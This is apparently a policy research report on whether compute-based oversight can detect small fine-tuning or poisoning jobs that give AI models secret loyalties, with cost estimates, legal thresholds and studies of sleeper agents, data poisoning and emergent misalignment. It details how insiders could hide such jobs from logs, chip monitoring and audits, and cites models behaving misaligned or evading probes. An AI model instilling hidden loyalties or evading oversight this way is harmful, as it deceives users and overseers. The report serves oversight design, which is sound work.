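# Small training jobs and the limits of compute-based oversight of AI developers

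## Compute-based oversight, and the claim that small training jobs escape it

Compute-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding what to examine based on how much computing a developer uses, where it happens, or what kind it is. A law may attach duties to every model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An international agreement may let inspectors monitor data centres for signs of a large training run. Both rely on the fact that training a leading model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. Changing the goals of a finished model takes much less computing, which is the basis for the claim that an insider, possibly the head of the company, could give a model a hidden loyalty without triggering any check based on computing power.

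### How training works and what it costs

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues any text in the style of its apparent author, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Later training teaches it to play one character consistently, typically a friendly assistant.

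That later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so anyone who wants to alter its aims can start from the finished weights and skip that expensive stage.

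A standard estimate of the cost is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the weights and the answer is in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes roughly twice as much again. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

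Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the pretraining run would occupy about 2,500 A100s for three months. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the pretraining compute, which one A100 would perform in about five hours. In practice, a model of this size would need several chips for their memory alone, and no real job reaches the rated speed, but neither correction changes the ratio much.

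LoRA cuts the operation count of fine-tuning by only about a third, because every token still passes forward and backward through the whole model. It saves more on memory and on the size of the output file. RL can take much more compute than fine-tuning, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. The scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that RL should take a larger share of compute as the total budget grows. Post-training as a whole is therefore not reliably small, and the claim that small training jobs escape oversight concerns a single job within it.

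### Why overseers chose computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that chips are physical goods that an overseer can identify, count and track, and that a few bottlenecks in the supply chain make this easier. Almost every other ingredient of AI, especially human skill, is much harder to quantify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the case for compute-based oversight in three properties: computing is detectable, because large runs draw a lot of power; excludable, because states can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable.

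Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the computing for a run before it begins, and has good reason to given the cost, so duties can apply while the model is still in training. A compute provider, the company that rents out the chips, can confirm the usage without seeing the data or the model's design. The amount of computing also tracks spending, which keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million at 2024 prices. At the same rate, the fine-tuning job above would cost around $4.

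Training compute is also practical to measure. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act describe it as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", in a passage quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the guidelines let a developer either track chip use or calculate compute from the model's architecture. The first method multiplies the number of chips by running time, rated speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, uses this method, with the share measured on the small model and carried over to the large one. Such figures come from the developer, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in EU, US or UK policy.

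Proposals for monitoring chips are meant to fill that gap, but they also focus on large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centre operators account for enough of their chip-hours to show that no large run could fit into the remainder. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for large training runs in a building's electricity use, without trusting the operator.

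Few advocates of compute thresholds thought them sufficient. Heim and Koessler propose them as an initial filter, followed by capability tests, and advise counting only pretraining compute. They note that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining (up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model), and that developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be a heavy burden. Leaving out fine-tuning makes sense for sorting models by capability, since 1% more compute hardly changes the total. But a compute threshold is a poor guide to loyalty, because it indicates only how capable a model is likely to be, and two equally capable models can be loyal to different parties.

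### What a secret loyalty is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to the operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model.

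Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which secret loyalties differ. Activation breadth covers when the loyalty operates. The narrowest loyalties wait for a trigger fixed by the attacker, such as a password, while the broadest have the model check every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action-space breadth covers what the model then does, from one action specified in advance to whatever it judges most useful.

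Lamerton and Roger give an example near the narrow end in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned models to encourage a user towards extreme acts only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician. The models behaved as ordinary assistants with everyone else. At the other end, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a model that always pursues a person's interests, without needing a password, and tries to pass the same loyalty on to later AI systems. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency for this kind of scheming, but may soon gain them.

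A fixed-trigger backdoor is one of three related problems that are easy to confuse with secret loyalties. It links a particular input to a particular response, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The attacker chooses both in advance, and the model needs no notion of whose interests it serves. Researchers differ on how to classify such backdoors. Under the definition of Kwon and colleagues, a backdoor that benefits an undisclosed principal still counts as a secret loyalty, though it falls in their narrowest category. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without needing a trigger. They add that the same technique may install both, with the difference lying in how capable the model is. Experiments on simple backdoors therefore provide some evidence about the broader threat, but not conclusive evidence.

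An open political slant is easier to detect. It appears in every conversation on the subject, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, although people will disagree over what a neutral answer would be. A preference that the developer has included in its published description of how the model should behave is also easier to detect, since customers, journalists and regulators can read it and object.

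Accidental misalignment means that training has produced aims nobody intended. There is no principal, so an investigator has no list of likely beneficiaries to test. Real cases can be hard to classify. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If that is true, the behaviour was undisclosed and had an identifiable beneficiary, but it lacked the deliberate act that the definition requires.

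### Why leadership is the hard case

Outsiders can plant text on public websites and hope that it ends up in a model's pretraining data. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne attribute attacks at this stage to insiders. They also suspect that companies vet these data less strictly. The insider they describe has legitimate access to weights, data and chips, and wants the altered model to reach users without anyone discovering the change.

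If that person is an engineer, the company is on the overseer's side. An outside body can reasonably rely on the company's access controls, on colleagues who review changes, and on logs that the engineer cannot easily rewrite.

A log that would expose an engineer may not expose a chief executive, because it may show only an approved job with an ordinary label, or an exception that somebody signed on instruction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential decisions on training and deployment. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The people who keep the records also report to them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen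 emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel because its cars ran clean under test conditions but polluted on the road.

Few executives run training jobs themselves, and their actions attract more attention inside a company than those of a junior researcher with direct access to the training pipeline. They would normally need help, and those helpers could disclose the job. AI agents may be weakening this safeguard, because a leader who can direct an agent to prepare a job needs fewer human accomplices. The instruction to the agent is also a record, but it helps oversight only if it survives and someone independent can read it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50.

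Compute-based oversight therefore needs a stricter standard of evidence. A check that relies on the company keeping honest records can catch an engineer who breaks the rules, but not a chief executive who has the records falsified.

### The claim as four premises

Set out in full, the claim is that a secret loyalty can enter a deployed model unnoticed by compute-based oversight because:

1. changing a model's goals takes little computing;
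2. rules keyed to large runs do not reach so small a job;
3. monitoring of chips cannot pick the job out, or the job can run on chips that the overseer does not count;
4. no other part of compute-based oversight links the job to the model that the company deploys.

The argument depends on all four. It may hold in only some cases, for example for narrow loyalties but not broad ones, or against leaders but not engineers. Even where it holds, an auditor might still discover the loyalty by testing the finished model, which doesn't require computing records.

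Experiments would refute Premise 1 if they showed that instilling a lasting and well-concealed loyalty takes a substantial fraction of the computing used in pretraining. This could happen if broad loyalties needed very large numbers of examples, or if ordinary later training kept eroding the loyalty and the attacker had to repeat the work at scale. Showing that backdoors take little compute is not enough to establish the premise. Microsoft researchers have shown that someone able to edit the stored weights can implant a fixed-trigger backdoor with no retraining (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), but obeying a trigger is very different from advancing a principal's interests.

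A legal text or binding commitment would refute premise 2 if it created a duty to report or re-test a covered model after any change, however small. Adding fine-tuning compute to the running total, as a recital of the EU AI Act suggests, would not be enough, because the job in the example above adds only one part in a million. Critics of thresholds usually discuss a different loophole. *Beyond Training* (2026), for example, lists fine-tuning among the ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a threshold. Here the model may have crossed the threshold long ago, with its developer complying in full, and the open question is whether the resulting duties cover later changes to the model.

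Premise 3 has two parts, and an opponent has to defeat both. To defeat the part about monitoring, an opponent would need a system that reliably flags a job of a few chip-hours when the operator is trying to hide it. Readings from the chip itself are a weak basis for such a system because the operator controls the hardware, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes. An external sensor is more promising. The one tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, the permitted work in that trial was idling and inference (running a finished model). A company that post-trains its models every week cannot promise to do no training, so an overseer would have to tell one training job from another. The sensor can also fail silently if the operator trains a model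 while the overseer is recording what permitted work looks like. To defeat the part about uncounted chips, an opponent would need an inventory complete enough to leave no spare capacity for a job of this size, which is far harder than ruling out a hidden cluster of thousands of chips.

Premise 4 would fail if overseers could take the weights that a company actually serves to users and trace them, step by step, to recorded jobs, with no unexplained differences. Parts of such a system have been proposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry of workloads and the partial re-running of declared jobs at a trusted data centre. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development, so that nobody can swap in a doctored copy. A company could run this system itself to guard against an engineer. If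 the system also had to guard against the company's leadership, someone outside the chain of command would have to hold the records and signing keys, and would need a way to learn what each recorded job had trained the model to do.

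## How much computing a change of goals takes

Premise 1 of the claim is that changing a model's goals takes little computing. The size of the model and the amount of training data determine how much computing is needed. Researchers need experiments to find out how much data a lasting and well-hidden loyalty requires, and so far they have done this only for simpler behaviours.

### An example job

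Suppose an insider fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights that take part in processing each token) on 60,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them once. That makes 60 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the job takes

6 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP,

or about 25 hours on one modern chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. Eight chips, the usual number in a server, would finish in about three hours.

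The number of conversations is close to the 60,237 used in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, and their length is a round guess. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, supports the chip speed. It reports that pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that speed the example job would take 29 hours.

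A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in some laws, is about 3 million times larger than the insider's fine-tuning job. This ratio somewhat exaggerates how small the job would be. Fine-tuning and pretraining the same model take the same compute per token, so the ratio depends only on the two token counts. Spending 10^26 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 170 trillion tokens, more than ten times the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. A developer with that much compute would more likely build a larger model. With a trillion active parameters, fine-tuning on the same conversations would take 250 chip-hours, or one part in 280,000 of the full run, which is still far too little to show up in a company's total compute use.

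Reinforcement learning (RL) takes more compute per token, because the model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token and six more to train on it. RL on 1 billion tokens therefore takes 8 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about three days on eight chips. The real time would be longer, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

| Job on a model with 100 billion active parameters | FLOP | Time on one chip | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
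|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 60 million tokens | 3.6 × 10^19 | 25 hours | 1 in 2.8 million |
| RL on 1 billion tokens | 8 × 10^20 | 23 days | 1 in 125,000 |
| A hundred such fine-tuning jobs | 3.6 × 10^21 | 104 days | 1 in 28,000 |
| A hundred such RL runs | 8 × 10^22 | 6.3 years | 1 in 1,250 |

### The campaign behind the final run

An insider is unlikely to succeed on the first attempt. Early versions might ignore the principal, reveal the loyalty to anyone who asks, or answer ordinary questions worse than before. A hundred RL runs would still use less than 0.1% of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP run, but they would occupy 1,000 chips for more than two days, or eight chips for more than nine months.

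This makes the campaign much easier to notice than its last run. At a company that post-trains models constantly, one job of a few hours looks like many others. A hundred jobs of three days each need a budget, a place in the queue and an explanation for the colleagues whose work they delay. They also leave more evidence behind. The insider has to test every version for the loyalty, and the transcripts of those tests will bring up the principal again and again. Failed versions are especially revealing, since some of them will have displayed the loyalty openly. (The tests add little computing. Ten thousand test conversations of 1,000 tokens cost about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 6% of the fine-tuning job.)

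If each run had a 1% chance of attracting a colleague's attention, independently of the others, a hundred runs would have a 63% chance of attracting it at least once. Assuming independence overstates the risk of detection, because a cover story that satisfies people once will probably satisfy them again. The assumption is least realistic when the insider runs the company and nobody feels free to ask questions.

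The figure of a hundred trials is a guess. Researchers tend to report the runs that worked, so published job sizes understate the computing needed to find a method. But an insider could run trials on a model a tenth of the size with a tenth of the computing, though the results might not carry over to the larger model.

### What small training sets have changed

The best-known evidence that a small job can alter a model's general disposition is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the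 time. It also gave misaligned responses to questions unrelated to code around 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some of its answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. At 1,000 tokens a task, a job of this size on the example model would take one chip about two and a half hours.

Other teams have produced similar changes with as little data or less. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on sets of 4,100 examples. Each set covered one subject and one task, such as giving medical advice. The resulting misbehaviour carried over easily to other subjects, but less easily to other tasks.

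For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers built misaligned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for testing. They used about 20 examples, repeated several times, to train smaller models to flatter users, and about 1,000 to train them to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

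A small and narrow training set can therefore have broad effects. This is limited evidence about loyalty, because the researchers did not choose how the models would answer unrelated questions. A model that recommends enslaving people attracts attention and serves no principal. The broad effect is also hard to control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined it in Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Giving the LoRA add-on more capacity reduced broad misalignment to nearly zero, even as the model wrote more insecure code. The pattern seemed specific to the 32-billion-parameter model and did not appear in smaller ones. Someone who wanted to instill a particular loyalty without any other visible change would need much finer control.

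### Poisoned data that need no extra job

An insider may not have to run a separate job. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered a fixed number of poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

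Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

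A compute monitor looking for unexplained jobs would miss the poisoning, because the chips process the poisoned documents during a training run that the company has planned, declared and paid for. On the example model, processing the 420,000 tokens would take about ten minutes of one chip's time in a run lasting months.

The backdoor in this experiment makes a model produce gibberish on cue, which does nothing for a principal. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training.

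### Comparison with ordinary post-training

Whether a job stands out depends on what the company normally runs. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain V3 and only 5,000 to post-train it, less than 0.2% as much. Reasoning models need more post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model built on the same pretrained base, gives a total of 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5% of the pretraining figure, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Of those hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental version trained on 512 chips for about eight days, 41,000 to the final model, and 5,000 to preparing the final model's fine-tuning data.

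On a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, the example fine-tuning job would take about nine chip-hours, or 0.2% of V3's small post-training budget. Its data would also be a small addition to a legitimate training set. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens, about 70 times as many as the example job uses.

The hundred RL runs would be easier to notice. On a model of V3's size, they would take about 21,000 chip-hours, which is four times what DeepSeek recorded for all of V3's post-training but only a seventh of the total for R1. An overseer who knew the company's normal usage might have spotted the runs next to V3's post-training but missed them next to R1's training.

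The amount of computing normally used for post-training is likely to keep growing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes reasoning results comparable with OpenAI's GPT-5 to a larger computing budget, and lists the post-training recipe among the things its developers want to refine. The scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, described earlier, also suggests that the RL share should rise with the total budget.

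If a company spent a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP budget on RL, the RL would use 10^25 FLOP, far too much for an overseer to ignore as a minor final step. Monitoring large RL runs would still not reveal the example job, which is nearly 300,000 times smaller. The growth of RL mainly helps an insider hide such a job, since a few thousand extra chip-hours are harder to notice among millions. But it also makes the insider's task harder, because any loyalty already in the model has to survive more training.

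### Whether a broad loyalty would cost far more

The behaviours that researchers have instilled so far are mostly simple or narrow, whereas the most dangerous loyalties would be broad.

More complex behaviour seems to need more data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports training a narrow loyalty on 60,237 conversations, whereas fewer than 1,000 examples were enough for a fixed-trigger backdoor with the same set-up. The narrow loyalty thus used at least sixty times as much data. If a broad loyalty required two further sixtyfold increases, the fine-tuning job would reach 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is still only 0.13% of a 10^26 FLOP run, although it would keep 1,000 chips busy for almost four days. There is no particular reason to expect increases of that size, but the calculation shows how much more data an insider could use before the computing became a substantial fraction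 of pretraining.

The margin is smaller with RL. A model might have to practise acting as an agent on long and varied tasks to learn a broad loyalty. If each attempt used 200,000 tokens, the 1 billion tokens in the example would cover only 5,000 attempts. If the loyalty needed 100 billion tokens instead, one run would use 8 × 10^22 FLOP and a hundred trials would use 8 × 10^24. That is 8% of a 10^26 FLOP run and would occupy 1,000 chips for more than seven months. Premise 1 would fail for the campaign as a whole, even though the final run remained small. The main uncertainty in the premise is which of these cases is closer to the truth, and experiments on fixed triggers cannot resolve it.

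Unwanted side effects could also increase the computing needed. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change unrelated behaviour. Someone aiming for loyalty to one executive might get a model that flatters every executive, or one that misbehaves so openly that testers reject it. Correcting either problem would take more examples or more trials, and probably both.

The small size of the tested models is a less serious objection. Most had between 600 million and 70 billion parameters, while leading models are thought to be considerably larger. But Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 600 million, and they cite earlier work in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. If the number of examples stays roughly constant as models grow, the tampering job shrinks relative to pretraining, because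 developers train larger models on more tokens. The trend so far would help an insider, but it might not hold at untested sizes.

On present evidence, premise 1 is secure for fixed-trigger backdoors and well supported for narrow loyalties. It is plausible for broad loyalties, but the margin depends on how much RL the insider would need and how many attempts would fail first.

### Whether later training would erase it

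Developers keep training a model after any given checkpoint, and often update it after release. A loyalty inserted midway must also survive this later training, including the RL that makes the model more capable and the safety training meant to correct bad behaviour. An insider could avoid this problem by inserting the loyalty at the very end of training, but there is no clear end if the company updates the model every few weeks.

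If later training erodes the change, the insider could repeat the job after each update. Running the example job 52 times a year would take only about 1,300 chip-hours, or 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. However, the insider would need the same access every time, and each repetition would give others another chance to notice.

The other possibility is a loyalty that later training does not remove. The classic evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors persisted through safety training. Adversarial training, which tries to provoke the bad behaviour to correct it, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Souly and colleagues add that persistence was more likely in larger models, and that Hubinger's team had not inserted the backdoors during pretraining.

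In a follow-up later in 2024, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect these sleeper agents. It remains unclear whether such probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

More recent experiments found that some changes do wear off. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed, even though every version worked almost perfectly at first. Because they had only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about why the rates differed.

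Emergent misalignment was easier to reverse. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good examples, misbehaviour fell to nearly zero in most cases, even when the good examples covered a different task from the bad ones.

A likely reason for the difference is that training corrects the behaviour a model displays. An emergently misaligned model gives bad answers to ordinary questions, so training on ordinary good examples helps correct it. A backdoor doesn't affect the model's behaviour until its trigger appears, which leaves later training with little to correct. The same should be true of a narrow loyalty. A broad loyalty would affect behaviour in many more situations, so training would have more chances to correct it, unless the model could recognise training and avoid showing the loyalty there. Giving the model that ability would be demanding and would probably increase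 the computing needed to instil the loyalty.

Some later training could help the insider. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is named for one such risk, that training a model to behave consistently may lock in its existing faults. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, could also help. Askin and colleagues found that students picked up a teacher's misalignment even when the teacher only scored text that the students had written. The teacher and student in these tests started from the same model, and the trait was general misalignment, so the result may not extend to a specific loyalty. If it did, a company could copy the loyalty into its next model through a legitimate training run, with no further work by the insider.

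### Changes that need no training

The smallest possible change leaves the model's weights alone. Most deployed models follow a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, and editing it takes no training compute. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that the person who made the change, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

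xAI said it had not intended the incident two months later, in which Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI again changed the prompt, this time to stop the behaviour. If this account is accurate, nobody had instructed or trained Grok to defer to Musk, and a complete record of xAI's training jobs would not have shown one intended to make it do so.

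Users noticed both problems within days. Grok had raised the South African claims in public replies, and the people asking the questions could see it searching for Musk's posts. An auditor with access can also read a system prompt in a few minutes, because it is plain text. Reading a model's weights after 25 chip-hours of hostile fine-tuning would not reveal the change as directly.

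## What legal thresholds and company commitments count

Premise 2 of the claim is that rules keyed to large training runs do not reach a job as small as the example, which takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Whether this is true depends on what a threshold is for. Most thresholds are for selection: they determine which developers or models carry legal duties. A threshold can also be for detection, if a developer must report crossing it. The example job is far too small for any existing threshold to detect. But a rule that uses a threshold for selection might still cover the job, because a model that exceeded the threshold long ago may still carry duties when somebody alters it.

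### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The act defines a systemic risk as one that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public security or fundamental rights. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

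The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should count all computing that directly updates the weights, including fine-tuning, and the computing that generates private synthetic training data, even for samples they throw away. Developers may leave out testing, failed experiments, the reward models used in RL and the training of teacher models used in distillation. The example job would therefore count towards the total, but most of an insider's failed attempts would not.

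Counting the job makes no practical difference, because the guidelines allow a 30% error in the compute estimate. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 83,000 times the compute of the example job. Developers report the total to two significant figures, so including the job would not change the reported figure even if they measured perfectly.

Under the guidelines, the treatment of later changes to a model depends on who makes them. If the original developer trains the model further, before or after release, it legally remains the same model and the developer does not have to submit a new notification. But the developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and assess its risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

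If another company modifies the model, it takes on the duties of a provider only when the change is significant. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of a significant change. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold, which is about 93,000 times the compute of the example job. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

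The one-third rule is based on the expectation that a modification of that size will noticeably change the model. That is reasonable, but small modifications can change a model too, as fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code showed. The compute figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could treat a small but dangerous modification as significant if it knew about it.

An insider's training job would normally fall under the rule for the original developer. The guidelines leave doubtful cases to individual assessment and suggest looking at who controls the weights. The company controls them whether an engineer or the chief executive orders the change.

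Treating an altered model as the same model can also weaken oversight. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers a model's whole lifecycle, so altering one of these models in 2026 would not bring its deadline forward.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the act in July 2026, but the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

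The threshold may still change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would reduce the number of models with extra duties, but it would not change how the act treats a small alteration to a model that is still covered.

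### Thresholds in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. A new executive order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, so the question is now historical.

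California's legislature dealt with fine-tuning more carefully in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a new covered model. Any less would have produced a "covered model derivative", so even a slightly altered model would have kept a defined legal status.

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the total includes fine-tuning and that a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

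SB 53 does not tie "substantially modified" to any amount of computing. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they will decide whether a change qualifies. A company could therefore count a change that took only a few chip-hours as substantial, but a company leader who wanted to hide the change would have a strong incentive not to.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and its amended definitions largely follow California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline helps only once someone has discovered the incident.

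The table compares the example job with these figures and with two proposals discussed below.

| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Number of example jobs |
|---|---|---|
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 280,000 |
| EU: outside modifier, default figure | 3.3 × 10^24 | 93,000 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 2.8 million |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed): new covered model by fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 | 830,000 |
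| Proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%, for a 10^26 FLOP model | 1.5 × 10^25 | 420,000 |
| Draft treaty: cap on post-training | 10^23 | 2,800 |

### Whether existing duties cover a small change

Defenders of thresholds have a good answer to these ratios. Heim and Koessler proposed thresholds as an initial filter, so thresholds don't need to capture changes made to a model after it has been selected. A frontier model is already covered, and its developer's duties attach to the model rather than to a particular training run, so they can apply to later changes however small. The EU's rule that a model remains the same model throughout its life supports this reading.

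The strength of this answer depends on what the duties require. Suppose someone at a covered company runs the example job on a deployed model and tells no one.

The company would not have to notify the EU of a large model again, but it would have to keep its documentation up to date, and leaving the job out would be a breach. However, the person hiding the job may control the documentation or be able to mislead the people who write it, and an omission does not alert anyone outside the company.

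Evaluation is more promising, because an evaluator might find the loyalty without knowing about the job. The EU requires continuous assessment but does not explicitly require new tests after every change to the weights. An evaluator who believes a model has not changed may reasonably rely on last month's results. Even a new evaluation could miss the loyalty if it tested only for dangerous capabilities, which the job need not affect.

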